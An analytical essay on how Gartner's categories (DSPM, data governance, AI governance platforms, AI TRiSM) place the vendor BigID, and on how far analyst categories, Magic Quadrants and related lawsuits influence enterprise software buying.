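Gartner mainly classifies BigID as a data company whose software helps govern AI. Its review site, Gartner Peer Insights, places BigID in four markets: DSPM, data and analytics governance, metadata management (organising information about data), and handling people's requests for their personal data. It does not list BigID as an AI governance platform. The site is only a rough guide to Gartner's views, because it lists Microsoft's Purview as an AI governance platform even though Microsoft is not in the Magic Quadrant for that market.

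BigID calls itself a "unified data and AI governance platform". It defines AI governance platforms as software that combines data governance, privacy management, data security and AI risk management, all of which it sells. Gartner's definition starts with policies and AI systems, and data governance can come from another product. BigID is close to the centre of the market by its own definition, but by Gartner's it could be just a supplier of data to another company's platform.

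BigID has several of the features that Gartner requires, including an AI inventory, risk assessments, audit evidence and data lineage. It can also mask sensitive data in prompts and answers. Data mapping is probably its best match. The fit is weaker for runtime enforcement, where Gartner expects controls for bias as well as data leaks, but bias testing doesn't appear on BigID's main product pages. BigID has workflows for assessing AI suppliers, but Gartner requires formal approval for new AI uses of every kind.

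The strongest support for BigID's description comes from Gartner's data governance analysts Raj and De Simoni, who describe BigID Next as a single platform for data, analytics and AI governance. They also write that vendors of security, compliance, AI TRiSM and data governance software are competing to provide the main platform for AI governance, and that data governance vendors have an advantage. In a 2025 Gartner survey, 74% of organisations used data governance tools to put AI governance into practice, and 28% used dedicated AI governance tools. Respondents could evidently name more than one kind of tool, so the 74% doesn't mean that data governance software was their main choice.

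That advantage did not extend to the AI governance Magic Quadrant, published in June. Only IBM and ServiceNow appear in both that report and January's data governance Magic Quadrant. The 13 data governance vendors missing in June include Collibra, which was a Leader in January and has a dedicated AI governance module. BigID's absence is therefore normal for a data governance vendor and is weak evidence about BigID in particular.

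BigID also describes itself differently to different buyers. On Amazon's software marketplace, it calls itself a "market-leading" platform for DSPM, data privacy management and data security, which is much closer to Gartner's classification.

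## Do analyst categories shape which AI governance software companies buy?

Analyst categories probably affect which AI governance products a company considers, but there is little evidence on how much they change what it buys. The most detailed research covers older kinds of business software, and part of it concerns Magic Quadrants, which rate vendors in a way that Market Guides do not.

In theory, when an analyst firm names a problem, buyers can more easily ask for a budget to solve it. They can then turn the category's definition into a list of requirements and use the vendors Gartner names as a shortlist. Vendors would respond by changing their products and marketing to fit the category.

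### A name and a budget

Gartner's best-known success in naming a market is enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that runs a company's accounts, orders, stock and staff records. Pollock and Williams (2009), in *Constructing IT Markets*, trace the term to Gartner in the early 1990s. Vendors and consultants then worked out what ERP meant in practice, and customers went on to tell stories about its benefits. In 2000 Gartner declared ERP dead and predicted that ERP II would replace it by 2005. Vendors quickly relabelled their existing products as ERP II, but one critic thought they had only reached "ERP-1.5".

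Analyst categories can also follow investment. In *Strategic Categorization*, a study of software producers and Gartner, Pontikes and Kim (2017) found that Gartner reports on categories that are large or attract investment, and stops reporting on those with fuzzy boundaries. They suggest that vendors have more influence over new categories than earlier research acknowledged. AI TRiSM shows some influence from both Gartner and vendors. Gartner coined the term, but companies such as Arize were already selling monitoring tools when the first guide came out.

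The evidence on budgets is weaker. Pollock and Williams did not measure budgets, but their interpretation is that an established category lets staff make the case for a type of software first and compare products later. This is plausible for AI governance, where a security chief could show the board Gartner's spending forecast as a sign that other companies are buying.

### Requirements and a shortlist

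In *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool*, Pollock and Williams also studied the Magic Quadrant. They attended industry conferences, interviewed vendors and customers, and followed one IT manager for a year with access to his email. At one conference, a senior Gartner analyst told IT staff that functions and cost no longer distinguished products as well as they once had. He said a vendor's vision and ability to execute should make up about half of a buyer's criteria. These are the two axes of the Magic Quadrant, so Gartner was at least trying to change what buyers asked for.

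A Market Guide does not plot vendors on axes, but it lists mandatory features that a purchasing team could copy into a tender. Copying the eight features of an AI governance platform would take a few minutes. It is unclear how often teams do this.

The best evidence on shortlists comes from a UK city council that Pollock and Williams observed in 2000 and 2001. The council wanted customer relationship management (CRM) software and sent Gartner its list of possible vendors for comment. Gartner's analyst kept his own list of some 500 CRM vendors, which did not include one of the council's favourites, a company the researchers call NewVendor.

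The analyst had never heard of NewVendor. He speculated that its product was a toolkit rather than a full solution, and warned that the council would be a guinea pig. NewVendor replied that it had not approached analyst firms because they had no category for what it sold. The council then asked Gartner for a proper briefing. Another analyst, an outsourcing specialist, met the company, said it had impressive clients and advised the council not to read too much into its absence from the list. As far as Pollock and Williams knew in 2009, NewVendor had still not broken into UK local government. It had also replaced its own name for its product with a more conventional one.

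Two analysts who worked in different categories reached very different views of the same company, which is good evidence that a category affects how an expert judges a vendor. The case is weaker evidence that a category decides a purchase. It involves only one council, which had found NewVendor without Gartner's help, and the first analyst also had a practical worry about who would support the software after installation.

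The council case applies to Market Guides better than research on ratings does, because NewVendor's problem was not fitting a category, and no chart was involved. But being left off a working list of 500 vendors is a worse sign than being left out of a guide that names only examples.

Many buyers also talk to analysts. Chapple's *How useful are analyst firms, and how are they used?* reports a survey in which 74% of Californian businesses used IT research and advisory services, mainly Gartner's. Among users of analyst firms, 97% used the reports and 69% spoke to analysts directly. A vendor missing from a guide may therefore still come up in these conversations, favorably or unfavorably.

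### How vendors adapt

The evidence that vendors respond to Gartner is clearer. The marketing director of one highly rated software company told Pollock and Williams that the company's answers to Gartner's questionnaire took around 50 pages and ranged from product strategy to individual features.

The IT manager they followed, whom they call Sergio, had doubts about Gartner's assessments but knew that his supplier, "SoftCo", cared about them. SoftCo had a poor rating for ability to execute, and its project at his organisation was struggling. Sergio built a relationship with a Gartner analyst, then told SoftCo that Gartner was watching the project closely. SoftCo sent highly competent staff to get the system running on time.

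That pressure came from a rating. A Market Guide doesn't rate vendors, so it probably has less influence on how they treat their customers. It can still affect what vendors call their products. BigID's use of the name AI TRiSM looks a little like the rush to ERP II, although BigID has since also added new functions, such as access control for prompts. Customers with AI assistants might have wanted those functions whatever Gartner called them.

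Gartner's Magic Quadrant chart may affect how many market categories there are. A blog post published by Oxford University Press (2016) argues, from ten years of fieldwork, that analysts created some markets to make up for the chart's limits. According to the University of Edinburgh Business School (2024), a chart stays readable with about 15 to 25 vendors, so analysts split crowded markets. This may partly explain why Gartner has divided up AI TRiSM, although the new markets also differ in what the products have to do.

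The Edinburgh researchers also found that categories now last for a much shorter time. A large company can take a year to choose software, and Gartner could split or rename the category before the company buys.

### Sales, funding and share prices

None of this shows how many sales a vendor gains from a listing. The closest evidence is Influencer Relations' *Gartner's Cool Vendors says winning boosts sales*, a survey that relies on what leaders of companies that won Gartner's Cool Vendor award said about its effect. The report acknowledges that causality is hard to prove and that the survey didn't try to prove it. Companies that win awards may already have been growing faster than others. Influencer Relations also advises vendors on dealing with analysts, so it benefits if vendors think analysts matter.

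Klus (2020) noted in *From Signalling to Endorsement* that little research had been done on the influence of industry analysts. His study looked at whether Gartner's award affected the funding of financial technology start-ups, so it concerns investors rather than customers.

The nearest evidence on share prices is a 1999 study by the sociologist Ezra Zuckerman, which Pollock and Williams cite. It found that the stock market valued companies less when the securities analysts covering their industries didn't cover them. Securities analysts are a different kind of analyst from Gartner's, and investors may well behave differently from a bank choosing software.

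Some evidence also suggests that vendors can do well outside the established categories. UC Davis describes research by Elizabeth Pontikes on software companies between 1990 and 2002, which found that companies that invented new category labels were more likely to go public. This association may not be causal, since more ambitious companies may be more likely to do both.

Gartner's 2025 surveys give some idea of which tools companies use to govern AI, but not how they chose them. A researcher could measure the effect of a listing by comparing the later sales of vendors just above and just below the interest-indicator cut-off for inclusion in Gartner's data governance Magic Quadrant, since these vendors should otherwise be fairly similar.

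### A bank chooses a starting list

Suppose a bank wants to control two AI assistants. One answers employees' questions from internal files, and the other helps staff draft replies to rejected loan applicants. What the bank looks for depends on which Gartner category it starts from.

| Starting list | What the bank would probably ask for | Chance that it considers BigID |
|---|---|---|
| AI TRiSM | An AI catalogue, a data map, continuous evaluation and runtime inspection, probably from several vendors | Fair, mainly for information governance |
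| DSPM | Discovery and classification of sensitive data, risk scores, access analysis and compliance reports | High |
| AI governance platform | An inventory, formal approvals, risk assessments, audit evidence and runtime enforcement | Low as the main platform, better as a source of data maps |

These chances are estimates based on BigID's products and its known places in Gartner's reports.

With a DSPM list, the bank would probably deal with the employee assistant first. It would find overshared salary files and close the folders, and BigID would be an obvious candidate. But nothing on the list would lead the bank to check whether the second assistant gives customers the correct reason for a refusal, so that problem could remain even if the bank bought a very good DSPM product.

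If the bank used an AI governance platform list, it would have to register both assistants, name their owners and approve their use. The loan assistant would get more attention because a wrong explanation to a customer is a legal risk. The bank would probably begin with the 13 vendors in the Magic Quadrant, so BigID would have to be introduced by a data team that already knew it, or be added to another vendor's platform.

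The AI TRiSM list covers both assistants, but the bank has more work to do because it has to decide which product covers which layer. BigID has an advantage that doesn't depend on Gartner's vendor table, because anyone who searches for "AI TRiSM" software may find a BigID product with that name.

However, the bank's existing needs influence which list it chooses. A security team that has just dealt with a data leak will tend to start from DSPM, while a compliance team preparing for an inspection will tend to start from AI governance. The category then partly reflects what the bank already wanted, so someone who looks only at the final shortlist could easily overestimate Gartner's influence.

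### Gartner sells to both sides

Gartner earns money from software buyers who subscribe to its research and from vendors that buy advice and reprints. Vendors use the reprints for marketing, because people who give their contact details to get one are probably shopping for software. Concentric AI, for example, offers Gartner's AI TRiSM guide in exchange for contact details. Someone who wants a free copy is therefore likely to get it from a company that Gartner listed, and to hear from its sales team soon afterwards.

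This gives Gartner a financial reason to publish reports on new categories, since vendors may want to license each one. Gartner also advises vendors on categories. In a client story, it describes helping a software company with revenue of about $330 million plan its entry into new categories, which then outgrew the company's core business by two to three times. Such advice is not improper, but Gartner also decides which categories deserve a report.

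Gartner responds that it separates evaluative research, which applies set criteria to vendors, from strategic advice (Kart, 2025, *How Gartner Experts Work With Vendors*). It has also denied being "pay for play" and argued that it wouldn't have a business without its independence (Gartner, 2017). That argument is reasonable because buyers would have little reason to pay for research that vendors could buy.

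A former Gartner analyst largely supports this in Securosis' *The Gartner Tax and Magic Quadrants*. He writes that vendors cannot directly buy a rating, that analysts earn the same however much a vendor spends, and that many analysts have a very negative view of vendors. He also accepts that money can influence the process. One likely way is access, because a vendor that pays for advice gets more time with analysts and can learn how they see its market.

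### The lawsuits by ZL and NetScout

Two vendors have sued Gartner over their ratings. ZL Technologies, which sold email archiving software, sued after Gartner rated it a Niche Player. It claimed $132 million in damages, according to Daily Research News Online's *Judge Rules for Gartner in Damages Case* (2009). A federal judge in California dismissed the case. Tushnet (2009) explains in *software ranking mere opinion not fact* that the judge treated Gartner's claim that its research was "independent and objective" as puffery, a promotional claim too vague to be false in law.

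ZL appealed and lost. In *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc* (2011), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a reasonable person would not read a position on Gartner's chart as a statement of fact about product quality. Only one of Gartner's 15 criteria directly concerned the product, and there was "no indication that Gartner's assessment is based upon product testing". The court concluded that nobody could prove such a placement true or false. The ruling is not a precedent.

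In 2014, NetScout, which sells network monitoring tools, made the more serious allegation that Gartner rewarded vendors that bought its services with better ratings. Nicastro's *Vendor Sues Gartner Over Magic Quadrant 'Pay to Play' Model* quotes the complaint, which calls Gartner's business model "extortionate by its very nature". According to iTnews' *Vendor sues Gartner over Magic Quadrant*, NetScout indicated that it had paid Gartner nothing for five years. Its chief executive also claimed that a Gartner analyst had told him NetScout was going nowhere because it spent too little on marketing. He took this to mean spending on Gartner, but the court documents contained no written evidence of it.

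The trial court ruled for Gartner in September 2017. According to the case summary reproduced in Penn's *Tort Law Supreme Court Opinion*, NetScout's own expert could not conclude that ratings were correlated with spending on Gartner's consulting. Connecticut's Supreme Court upheld the result on 21 January 2020 (Midpage, *NetScout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner*, 2020), but on a different ground, that everything Gartner had published about NetScout was opinion.

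The Supreme Court decided NetScout's case against Gartner on the ground that Gartner's statements were opinion, which the law can protect whether or not the author is independent. NetScout failed to prove its allegation, but Gartner (2020) went too far in announcing that the case had affirmed its independence and objectivity.

The cases don't settle how much ratings affect sales either. Both ended before a trial, so the $132 million is only ZL's own figure.

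Gartner's marketing gives a different impression from the rulings. Its *Choose a technology vendor with confidence* offers the Magic Quadrant to buyers who want to know "which providers truly deliver". Keith Andes, another former Gartner analyst, is more cautious in ITSM.tools' *Most Software Buyers Misuse the Gartner Magic Quadrant*. He says the Quadrant rates how vendors perform in a market, not the quality of their products, and that a Leader placement is not a recommendation to buy. A Market Guide, which doesn't rate vendors, gives buyers even less help in choosing a product.

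### What else decides a purchase

Categories still save buyers a lot of work. Most companies rarely buy major software and can't judge it properly until they have used it. Few could study more than 100 AI governance vendors on their own. Categories also give colleagues a shared vocabulary. If the bank's lawyers and engineers agree on what an AI inventory has to contain, they can compare products without first arguing about the term. Pollock and Williams accept these benefits but warn that analysts can overlook vendors that don't fit their categories.

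Other factors, such as regulation, may matter more than analyst categories. A bank has to satisfy its regulators whether or not Gartner has a name for the software that keeps its records. Gartner itself forecasts that AI governance platforms will grow mainly because of regulation, which suggests that much of the demand would exist without the category.

The wide use of data governance tools to govern AI suggests that existing suppliers also have a strong position. A bank that already runs ServiceNow or IBM software may add a module without looking at any analyst's list. This could help BigID where it is already installed, and its strategy of adding to other companies' governance tools should help it sell to banks that have chosen another main platform.

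Product trials can correct a buyer's impressions only of the vendors on its shortlist. The bank could put a fake salary file in a shared folder, ask its employee assistant about pay in 20 different ways, and count how many answers each product blocks. It could then repeat the questions from a payroll manager's account, which should get answers. The bank would learn more about BigID's prompt controls from this trial than from any of Gartner's categories, but a bank that started from the AI governance Magic Quadrant might never invite BigID.
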